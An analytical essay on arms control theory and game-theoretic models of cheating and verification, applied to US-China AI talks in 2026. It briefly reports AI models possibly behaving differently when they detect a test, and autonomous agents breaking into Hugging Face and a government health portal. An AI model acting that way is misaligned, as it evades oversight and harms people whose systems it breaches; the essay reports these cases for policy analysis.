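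The United States and the Soviet Union once ran joint experiments to find out how well their instruments could monitor nuclear tests. Both countries drew new conclusions about what the instruments could do without having to take each other's word for it. Other verification methods include satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections, though The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warns that an inspection shows only one place at one time.

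Verification does not have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for Reagan on the INF Treaty, considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. His definition, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, is about protecting a country from the consequences of cheating, so it would allow a treaty that misses violations as long as they stay small.

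Some commitment devices work through sunk costs, which a state cannot recover. The INF Treaty required the superpowers to eliminate the missiles it covered. A government that wants its missiles back has to pay for them again, and the other side may notice the rebuilding. But changing course can be much easier for one side than for the other. In 2013 President Obama proposed that the United States and Russia make further nuclear cuts in parallel, without a binding treaty. Gallagher thinks Obama's officials had little reason to expect Russia to agree, since the United States could have reversed its cuts much more easily than Russia could.

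Penalties that the parties fix in advance are another kind of commitment device. The "snapback" clause of the Iran nuclear deal, which let the other parties restore sanctions if Iran violated the deal, was almost an automatic penalty, though another party first had to accuse Iran. It also applied only to Iran. Perkovich writes that Iran was complying when the United States left the deal, and snapback gave Iran no protection against that.

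A state can also give a third party custody of something it would need in order to cheat. Two rivals might each, for example, deposit enriched uranium with a neutral country, which would release it only on terms that both had accepted. This goes further than monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate, because a custodian can refuse to hand over material for a weapon, while an inspector can only report that a state has taken it. Both sides would still need to trust the third party, and Egel and Vaynman add that an outside monitor has to be able to keep each state's secrets. But trust in an institution may be easier to find than trust in an enemy.

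### A Chinese argument for verifiable AI safety

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument about AI in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong writes that people who want to rebuild trust before cooperating have the order wrong. Cold War arms control went ahead without trust, using seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither side had to rely solely on the other's good intentions.

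She thinks assurances about AI fail in both directions. Beijing sees safety evaluations based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington finds a safety pledge not very reassuring if outsiders cannot verify it, even if the pledge is sincere.

Dong proposes rigorously testing a model's most dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people, before its release. Third parties would run the tests, and others could repeat them. After release, the system would record which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that reveals any tampering. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing the model's data or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Mathematical proofs could sometimes settle whether a model's claims about the code it wrote are correct. Such a proof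 checks the code only against a description of what it should do, so it can miss a harm that nobody thought to describe.

Dong wants independent, jointly designed checks that would bind Chinese developers too. One academic's article is not evidence of Chinese government policy, but it does bear on Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China expects only Americans to obey limits on AI. If China were planning to cheat, it would have reason to resist such checks, so the United States could test their claim by offering them.

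Dong's proposals suit some AI agreements better than others. Reliable records of what a system did would help to enforce a duty to report accidents, but they would be much less useful for enforcing a cap on training, because a developer could train a model in secret and never submit it for testing. Dong also acknowledges that states will argue over where to draw red lines and where the test data comes from. Models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. She therefore wants continuous verification that is designed, as in arms control, for states that might try to evade it.

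### Where the case is weakest

The case for negotiating without trust assumes that both sides believe they gain from the limit, that cheating is detected in time, and that someone responds to it. Supporters and critics disagree about whether these assumptions hold for a particular rival and limit.

Even when rivals share a danger, they may not both see a gain in an agreement. Egel and Vaynman stress that inspections can expose secrets unrelated to compliance, so a state may refuse a limit it would otherwise like. Perkovich describes similar fears in China, whose leaders think that openness about their nuclear forces would help the United States target them. They also doubt that Washington would accept real parity, and probably fear that a new administration would abandon the bargain. A state may therefore refuse to negotiate because it is afraid, and not only because it is aggressive.

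Better offers might win over a frightened state. Egel and Vaynman suggest trading different kinds of concessions, as the Iran deal traded nuclear limits for relief from sanctions. They also want the United States to consider limits on its missile defences. Perkovich quotes Brad Roberts, an American defence expert, complaining that his colleagues have been better at explaining why Russian and Chinese restraint would benefit the United States than at proposing a deal that would benefit everyone. But the critics are right that no such offer will satisfy a government whose main aim requires the weapons under discussion.

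The two camps agree in principle on how early violations must be detected, but disagree about which violations are significant. Axelrod argues that an arms control agreement can be stable only if the other side detects accumulating violations while it can still make cheating unprofitable. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reached much the same standard as Nitze after reviewing almost 40 years of arms control.

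Gallagher contrasts Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues, who asked for "adequate" verification, with the Reagan administration, which demanded "effective" verification, a much stricter standard. Schelling's group thought that the risk of war depended more on whether each side could retaliate than on the exact balance between their arsenals, so they considered satellites and other national means good enough for limited agreements. Reagan's officials thought that even a small shift in Moscow's favour could be disastrous, and they wanted inspectors on the ground. People who agree about what satellites can detect may therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable.

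Some violations, or possible violations, also stay hidden for a long time. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type covered by the INF Treaty. According to The Foreign Service Journal, this was how the United States first learned that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had these missiles. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was unclear whether Moscow had broken it, but American monitoring had failed to find the missiles.

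Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as Iklé argued. In a working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate why the response matters so much. A state that cheats on a partner who complies gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose a response would take 4 points from the cheater, inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, and the victim responds to 40 per cent of those they catch. The cheater then expects to lose 0.9 × 0.4 × 4, or 1.44 points, which is less than it gains by cheating. Perfect inspections would raise the expected loss only to 1.6. With the original inspectors and a 60 per cent chance of a response, the expected loss would be 2.16, which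 is more than the gain.

The Soviet violations can support either side of this argument. Egel and Vaynman see them as evidence that cooperation can survive cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a conservative think tank's paper from the Cold War, cited the SS-25 as evidence that nothing had deterred Moscow, and rejected the idea that the joint commission where each side could bring complaints had improved compliance. Schelling and Halperin, as Gallagher explains, had expected compliance disputes to continue the negotiations, with the two sides arguing about what a rule meant, why one of them was breaking it and how to fix the problem. By that standard, the long argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar was a success, because the Soviet Union eventually corrected the violation. A critic would reply that Moscow kept whatever advantage the radar gave it in the meantime. Who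 is right depends largely on how much that advantage mattered, and a violation that took years to correct could do much more harm if the forbidden capability were decisive within months.

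## The case for narrow agreements made from strength

Some officials and analysts share the critics' low opinion of a hostile rival but still want to negotiate with it. They would sign only agreements that benefit both sides even if neither trusts the other, and they would keep or widen their own country's lead. If a rival would gain little by breaking an agreement, detecting and responding to violations matters less.

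Chris McGuire makes this case for AI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published before President Trump's meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May 2026. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He recommended a dialogue limited to AI safety and "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls.

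Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, has defended a similar combination for a different reason. McGuire sees pressure as a way to get a better agreement later. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that limits on military AI and the AI race were "two very different" matters. On the race, he said only that the United States had to stay ahead. A lead may still be worth having if a government never intends to bargain with it, but it doesn't give that government leverage in negotiations.

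### How a lead could produce an agreement

McGuire granted that the United States and China share some dangers, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to develop a biological weapon. But he thought Beijing worried more about falling further behind. He put China eight months behind, and argued that it would not accept an effective agreement while it believed it could catch up and did not fear punishment for cheating.

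He saw three ways to change this. The United States could loosen its export controls and hope that a stronger China would behave well. It could wait for a frightening event to do for AI what the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 did for nuclear weapons. Or it could tighten the controls, which he thought could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He preferred tighter controls because a China that was far behind, and afraid of what American models could do, would have reason to want limits on them. He also expected China to comply, for fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating.

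In a simple example with invented numbers, a longer lead gets the leader better terms but doesn't make an agreement any more possible. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points, and that the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. An agreement would avoid the disaster and let the two sides divide the 10 points. If both think the follower has an even chance of winning, each expects 4 points from racing (0.8 × 0.5 × 10). If both think its chance is 10 per cent, the follower expects 0.8 and the leader 7.2. In both cases racing is worth 8 points in total and agreeing is worth 10.

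A lead helps more when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the follower puts its own chance of winning at 50 per cent and the leader puts it at 20. The follower then holds out for 4 points and the leader for 6.4, a total of 10.4 when they have only 10 to divide. With these numbers, they can agree only if the follower's estimate of its chances is no more than 25 percentage points above the leader's estimate of them. Export controls that lowered the follower's estimate to 30 per cent would reduce its demand to 2.4 points and make a bargain possible. McGuire's argument is strongest in this form, since he stresses what China believes about catching up. But if the controls also make the leader more confident, it will demand more, and the two may stay as far apart as before.

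The leader also has to offer something. McGuire imagines an eventual deal with modest limits on American AI. But he wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue, even though he says China has asked for them to be relaxed. That would leave American restraint as the main thing the United States could offer. A government with a two-year lead may see little reason to restrain itself, and China would have little way to hold it to a promise. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and a larger lead makes it worse.

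Building a lead takes time as well. Even if Chinese developers made no progress, the gap could grow by only one month each month, so extending it from 8 months to 24 would take at least 16 months. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months, which would make them 16 times as capable before the leverage was in place. Anyone who accepts his strategy therefore needs a way to reduce the danger in the meantime.

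### Coordination measures and caps on capability

A hotline works only if both sides use it. If an AI system in one country accidentally attacks a power grid in the other, both governments want to establish quickly that nobody ordered the attack. A government that ignored the call would raise the risk of retaliation against itself. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once each side expects the other to take part, neither gains by dropping out, so the arrangement needs no inspectors or penalties. A cap on training is different because a state that secretly exceeds it may gain an advantage over a rival that complies.

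Many proposals fall somewhere between a hotline and a cap.

| Measure | What a state could gain by breaking it | What the other side could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Almost nothing | A way to clear up a misunderstanding |
| Duty to report AI incidents | It avoids embarrassment and keeps a weakness secret | Warning of a danger, and some false reassurance |
| Human control of military decisions | Faster decisions in a war | Protection against an attack started by a machine's error |
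| Cap on training | A more capable model | Its lead, and possibly its security |

A duty to report incidents therefore creates some temptation to cheat, because a report might reveal what a secret model can do or how poorly its owner controls it. But a government that hides an accident gains much less than one that hides a training run, and its rival is not much worse off than without the agreement. The main added risk is that officials come to treat silence as proof that nothing has happened.

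Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described to the American state-funded broadcaster VOA how notification might work. Each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that they would probably notify each other if an autonomous agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

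Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another expert in VOA's report, expected the governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo thought such a channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

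### The American and Chinese talks since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He was responsible for the policy on the American side, so his account is not neutral. Later that year, the two countries agreed that a human, not an AI system, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire considers this agreement sensible but a poor model for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. He also thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of using AI.

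AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The leaders signed nothing on AI, and Stan (2026) counted this as a failure in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

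Before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). The visit nevertheless produced the first AI arrangement that both governments put in writing under Trump. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

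*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council texts, which are almost the same. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly in wording, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither text mentions limits on what either country may build. According to VOA, McGuire said at a panel discussion afterwards that these results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, though he thought dialogue could help to build confidence.

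Bessent gave more detail about the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", but said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

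Less than a week later, the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Under the rule released on 16 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exporters also need licences to send certain advanced chips and servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent's department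 was therefore responsible for both the offer to talk and the new pressure.

The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Trump and Xi met that day in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, their agreement covered more than nuclear weapons, which McGuire had thought unlikely.

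### What the two governments have confirmed

Both governments have confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in writing. But the understanding on military AI appears in no written statement released after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, relays the official news agency's account, in which Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That principle is broader than the understanding, and the account doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

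Bessent's wording also left the scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break a rule about any decision but comply with one about major actions. He didn't say what a human has to do, either. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than an adversary. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Each side has its own reasons to fear a machine's mistake, which may give it some incentive to keep the pledge, but the pledge is more vulnerable to cheating than a hotline is.

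As of early December, the leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investment site's summary of press reports, lists AI regulation among the subjects. The two governments had also promised to hold a session of the new dialogue by the end of November. The published accounts of Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but don't make clear whether officials also held that session.

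### Objections from sceptics of negotiation

McGuire believes China treats safety talks as a way to get technology, so a sceptic may ask why the United States should hold them. The talks let Beijing present itself as a responsible partner, and American officials who want a successful summit may delay measures that would spoil it. The Heritage Foundation (2026) expected few major announcements from the coming summit, but in September it recommended using the meeting to make China carry out its earlier commitments, without making strategic concessions.

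China's response to the chip rule gives this worry some support. The foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and the commerce ministry said it departed from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meetings had given Beijing a new argument against export controls. But in this case, dialogue did not stop the United States from applying pressure. It released the rule three days before the presidents met, and the meeting went ahead.

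One case cannot show how often an administration holds back a measure for the sake of a summit. The rule may also not have been part of a bargaining strategy. Rush Doshi, a China official under Biden, attributed the rule to a controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive, according to VOA. American policy also falls short of the maximum pressure McGuire wants, because Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, with a licence.

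Sceptics also fear that talks will slow the country that is ahead. This objection applies much more to caps than to hotlines, which do not require a government to cancel any research. Bessent has continued to argue that American laboratories must stay at the frontier as the best defence against Chinese models. Exchanging test methods carries more risk than a hotline, because a detailed test of a model's hacking skills might teach the other side something about hacking. The United States could reduce that risk by sharing general procedures and keeping the most sensitive test material secret.

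### Objections from advocates of broader limits

People who want real limits on AI object that pressure leads a rival to expect exploitation. If China held back, the United States might use the pause to extend its lead. In the stag hunt used earlier, a state arms once it puts the chance of facing an exploitative rival above one third. If a new export control raised China's estimate from, say, 25 to 40 per cent, a China that had been willing to hold back would start to race, and American officials might take this as proof that it had always intended to.

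McGuire replies that China has shown no such restraint. He accuses it of smuggling chips and copying American models, and thinks looser controls would only help it do more of both. If China's preferences are those of the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would achieve nothing and pressure would do little harm. But he also reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, which creates a difficulty for his strategy. Officials who accept that lesson might be least willing to make concessions when their country is weak.

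Pressure would be more persuasive if China could end it by changing its behaviour. The United States could say which controls it would relax in return for which verified limits, much as in the Iran deal. McGuire rejects this exchange because chips would help China catch up. His position is consistent, but it gives China less reason to believe it would benefit from complying. China can apply pressure too. After the chip rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and at the end of November Beijing announced export controls on some robots and their components. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* does not say that the robot controls were a response to the American rule.

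Advocates of limits also point out that incident notices don't slow a race. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". If both governments believe this, their companies will keep building more capable systems, and the channel will carry news of accidents that a slower pace might have prevented. A hotline would not meet the demands of Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called in the same month for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA.

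Supporters of narrow agreements can accept this and still want the channel, since it could keep an accident from becoming a war even if the race doesn't slow. Some also hope it will lead to further agreements, and Sisson told VOA that even a modest one could provide a foundation for later cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests the same year, which is an encouraging precedent. But McGuire credits both agreements to the fear left by the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which case the hotline may have done little to bring about the test ban.

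## When reciprocity holds a rival that would rather cheat

Unlike a hotline, a cap on weapons or AI training needs some enforcement. Such a cap can hold even with a rival that feels no obligation to keep its word, if the rival expects to lose more later than it gains by cheating now. We can use game theory to calculate when this condition is met.

### One choice and many

If two states in the prisoner's dilemma choose once and never deal with each other again, they are right to give up on agreement, because each does better by arming no matter what the other does.

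Repeating the choice a known number of times doesn't produce restraint. Slantchev (2004), in the lecture notes *Game Theory*, explains why by reasoning backward from the last period, when both states arm because there is no future in which to punish anyone. Restraint in the second-to-last period therefore earns no reward, so both arm in that period too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so they arm from the start. Rival states seldom know when their rivalry will end, so this argument usually doesn't apply to them. But if two states both expected a new technology to settle their contest by a certain date, their situation would be close to a game with a known end.

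If the relationship has no known end, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Let T be a state's payoff in each period from arming alone, R its payoff from mutual restraint and P its payoff from mutual arming. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, 10 points next period are worth 9 points now. A state may have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts that the relationship will last.

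Suppose each state restrains until it sees the other arm, and then arms for ever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". A state that keeps the bargain gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P from then on, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A rival with a δ of 0.9 would get 30 points from restraint and 14 from cheating, so it keeps the bargain. A rival with a δ of 0.4 would get 5 points from restraint and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats. Neither calculation depends on whether the rival is honest or friendly.

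Whether reciprocity can prevent cheating depends on the terms of the agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows that unequal bargains are harder to enforce because the state with the worse deal has more to gain by cheating. If mutual restraint gave one state 4 points and the other 2, the favoured state would keep cooperating with a δ (the weight it gives to future payoffs) of only 0.25, but the other would need 0.75. A weak state may still accept poor terms if it would be even worse off without an agreement. McGuire's plan to negotiate from a long lead therefore depends on the lead leaving China badly off without an agreement. If the lead only produced terms that favoured the United States, China would be more likely to cheat.

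### Late and uncertain detection

The calculation so far assumes that the other side notices cheating after one period. If it needs L periods to notice and respond, the cheater collects T for all of them, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Fearon derives an equivalent condition for a game in continuous time, with a "detection lag" that covers slow responses as well as slow discovery. With the payoffs used here, δ^L must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, δ^L is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the other side has to detect the cheating and respond within six. The limit is three periods if the rival's δ is 0.8, and thirteen if it is 0.95. If a period is a year, monitors who took six years to catch a fairly patient rival would still deter it, though that is much slower than most critics would tolerate. But this holds only if six years of cheating bring no more than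 2 extra points a year.

In practice, nobody can promise to find a violation by a certain date. Let q be the chance that the other side both detects and answers a violation in a given period. A state that cheats for one period gains T − R. With probability q, it then loses R − P in every later period, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)].

At a δ of 0.9, this comes to about 11 per cent. At those odds, a state could cheat continuously for nine periods on average before the other side responded, which is longer than the six allowed when the delay is fixed. The odds still deter it because the response might come in the first or second period, when the cheater has the most to lose.

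In the earlier inspection example, cheating was worthwhile despite a 36 per cent chance of detection and response, more than three times the chance needed to deter it here. The cheater there lost 4 points once, while here it loses 2 points in every later period, worth 18 points at a δ of 0.9. A continuing relationship can therefore make up for much weak inspection and government hesitation, as long as the victim sometimes responds.

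### When one violation is decisive

All these results assume that arming alone is worth only 5. Raising that value while keeping δ at 0.9 quickly makes the agreement harder to maintain.

| Payoff from arming alone (T) | Longest delay that still deters | Lowest chance of detection and response in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 periods | 11% |
| 9 | 2 periods | 33% |
| 12 | 1 period | 50% |
| 21 | 1 period | 100% |
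| Above 21 | None | None |

The limit is 21 because permanent retaliation can take no more than 18 points from the rival. If one period of unanswered cheating brings the rival more than 18 points above the 3 it would get from restraint, it will cheat even when it is certain to be caught, so better inspectors would make no difference. This is the sceptics' best formal argument, and it depends more on the weapon than on the rival's character. A rival that would keep a treaty on ordinary missiles for decades might break a treaty on a decisive weapon at the first opportunity.

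A decisive advantage could also make punishment ineffective. The condition assumes that a cheater gets only 1 point a period once the victim has responded. If the cheater were by then so far ahead that it could expect 3 points a period whatever the victim did, retaliation would not hurt it, and the agreement would fail even with T at 5. With T at 5 and certain detection, the agreement holds only if a caught cheater expects less than about 2.8 points a period.

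δ also falls when one side could win the race outright. Suppose a state would otherwise have a δ of 0.9, but there is a 50% chance each period that one side wins and the contest ends. The state's effective δ is then 0.45, so with the original payoffs it cheats even if its rival responds in the next period.

Research on war has found related limits. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) summarises a leading explanation of war, in which power shifts so far and so fast that a declining state cannot believe a rising state's promise to compensate it, and attacks first. The paper calls this explanation incomplete because it doesn't say how fighting would solve the problem. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and a "war constraint" restricts how far they can limit their military competition.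 A treaty that left both sides almost unarmed might run into such a constraint, because even a small secret force would then be very valuable.

The sceptics' argument holds only if the rival gains its advantage before the other side can respond, so the length of a period matters. According to *Arms Races and Cooperation*, if a state can answer its opponent's move after a week, the game should be modelled as one played every week. An annual δ of 0.9 is a weekly δ of about 0.998, which raises the limit on T from 21 to about 990 when payoffs are measured as weekly rates. The total gain needed to make cheating worthwhile barely changes, at roughly 19 points in annual terms with weekly moves and 18 with yearly moves, but the rival would have to make that gain in a week instead of a year.

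For most weapons this favours agreement. A few extra missiles would not have let either superpower escape retaliation, so a violator in the Cold War would have needed years to gain a decisive advantage. AI could be different. If models double in capability every four months, as McGuire wrote, a state that took a year to discover and answer a violation would have given its rival time for an eightfold improvement. Nobody knows whether that would be decisive. Negotiators could allow for the uncertainty by setting the limit far below any capability they feared, so that a violator would still be far from that capability when it was caught.

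### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is easy to analyse but more severe than most governments would want. The best-known milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the other side's previous move. With the original payoffs, a rival that cheats once against tit-for-tat and then returns to restraint gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 points and loses 3 a period later, so the threat deters it if δ is at least two thirds.

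Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised. He recruited entrants for the first mainly from experts in game theory (Axelrod, 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). They submitted 14 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest average score. The second tournament had 63 programs. Axelrod didn't tell the entrants how long the games would be, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last round. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants had seen the earlier results.

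Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success partly to its being "nice", meaning that it was never the first to cheat. It also punished cheating at once, resumed cooperation as soon as the other program did, and was simple enough for others to understand. It can never finish a game ahead of the other player, but it won overall because it scored well with many partners while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores.

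Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won another 31 per cent. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or mostly hostile. Knight and colleagues also found that the other entries had suited tit-for-tat unusually well. The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and many entrants seem to have designed theirs to work well with something like tit-for-tat. In a larger tournament of 272 programs, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries but finished only sixteenth. Researchers had trained most of the leading programs by machine, and these appeared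 to do well partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

The tournaments are therefore modest evidence for arms control. They measure average success against many strategies, while a government facing one hostile rival cares about what that rival will do and how much the government itself could lose. Tit-for-tat limits that loss. Against a rival that always arms, it scores 0 in the first period and 1 in every later one, which is one point less in total than a state that armed from the start. A state therefore risks little by using it to find out whether the rival will reciprocate, unless one period of advantage is decisive.

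### False alarms and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose both states use it and A wrongly concludes that B has armed. A arms in response, B arms a period later in response to A, and they keep taking turns. Each state's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 instead of 3, although neither wanted to cheat. The cycle lasts until another mistake ends it or makes it worse.

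When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Tit-for-tat lost first place and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The researchers caution that the test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors. One principle they draw from other recent research on these tournaments is to be more generous where errors are common. "Generous" versions of tit-for-tat leave some apparent violations unanswered, which can break a cycle of retaliation.

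Permanent retaliation fares worse still, because a single false alarm ends the agreement. Suppose the monitors report a violation in 5 per cent of periods when both states have complied. Restraint would then last 20 periods on average. At a δ of 0.9, the agreement would be worth the equivalent of 2.4 points a period instead of 3. If each alarm led to only two periods of mutual arming, the agreement would be worth 2.8. False alarms also make cheating more tempting, since a state that will probably lose the agreement anyway has less to lose by cheating. With permanent retaliation, the chance of catching a real violation needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 21 per cent.

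A punishment that ends is a weaker deterrent than a permanent one, though. Slantchev calculates how long a punishment must last to deter cheating if both states then return to restraint. His payoffs differ slightly from those used here, but in both cases cheating gains as much in one period as punishment takes away in the next, so his results carry over. One period of punishment is never enough. Two are enough if detection is certain and δ is at least 0.62. If detection is uncertain and δ is 0.9, the chance of detection and response must be at least 58 per cent for two periods of punishment, 27 per cent for five, and 11 per cent for permanent punishment.

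A government that wants a forgiving agreement, with short punishments, therefore needs to invest in good monitoring. Severe punishments can make up for poor monitoring, but poor monitoring is also likely to trigger them by mistake, so the agreement may collapse even though nobody cheated.

These figures also support proportionate retaliation. Suppose a violator gains a certain amount in one period, and the response costs it the same amount in each of two periods. That response will deter the violation if the chance of detection and response is at least 58 per cent. A small violation therefore needs only a small response. If the victim had to abandon the whole treaty to respond, it would have a reason to ignore minor breaches.

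The victim must also want to carry out its threat. Teaching slides from the University of Michigan describe choosing a punishment as balancing deterrence against credibility, and note that permanent retaliation hurts the punisher too. After a violation, both states would do better to renegotiate and return to 3 points each than to stay at 1 forever, so a rival that expects to renegotiate has less to fear from the threat.

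Tit-for-tat looks more believable but has a similar flaw. Slantchev shows that, except at particular values of δ, a state facing another tit-for-tat player would at some point do better by abandoning the strategy. At a δ of 0.9 with the payoffs used here, retaliating starts a cycle of violations worth about 2.6 points a period, while ignoring the first violation is worth 3. Punishments of fixed length avoid this problem if both sides know that restraint will resume only after the full term. Neither side then gains by restraining early, because the other will still be arming.

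### What the folk theorem proves

The folk theorem is a general result about repeated games, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. In the version that James Friedman published in 1971, which Slantchev sets out, players who are patient enough can sustain, as an equilibrium of the repeated game, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game would. In the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient states can therefore sustain any feasible result that gives each of them an average payoff of more than 1.

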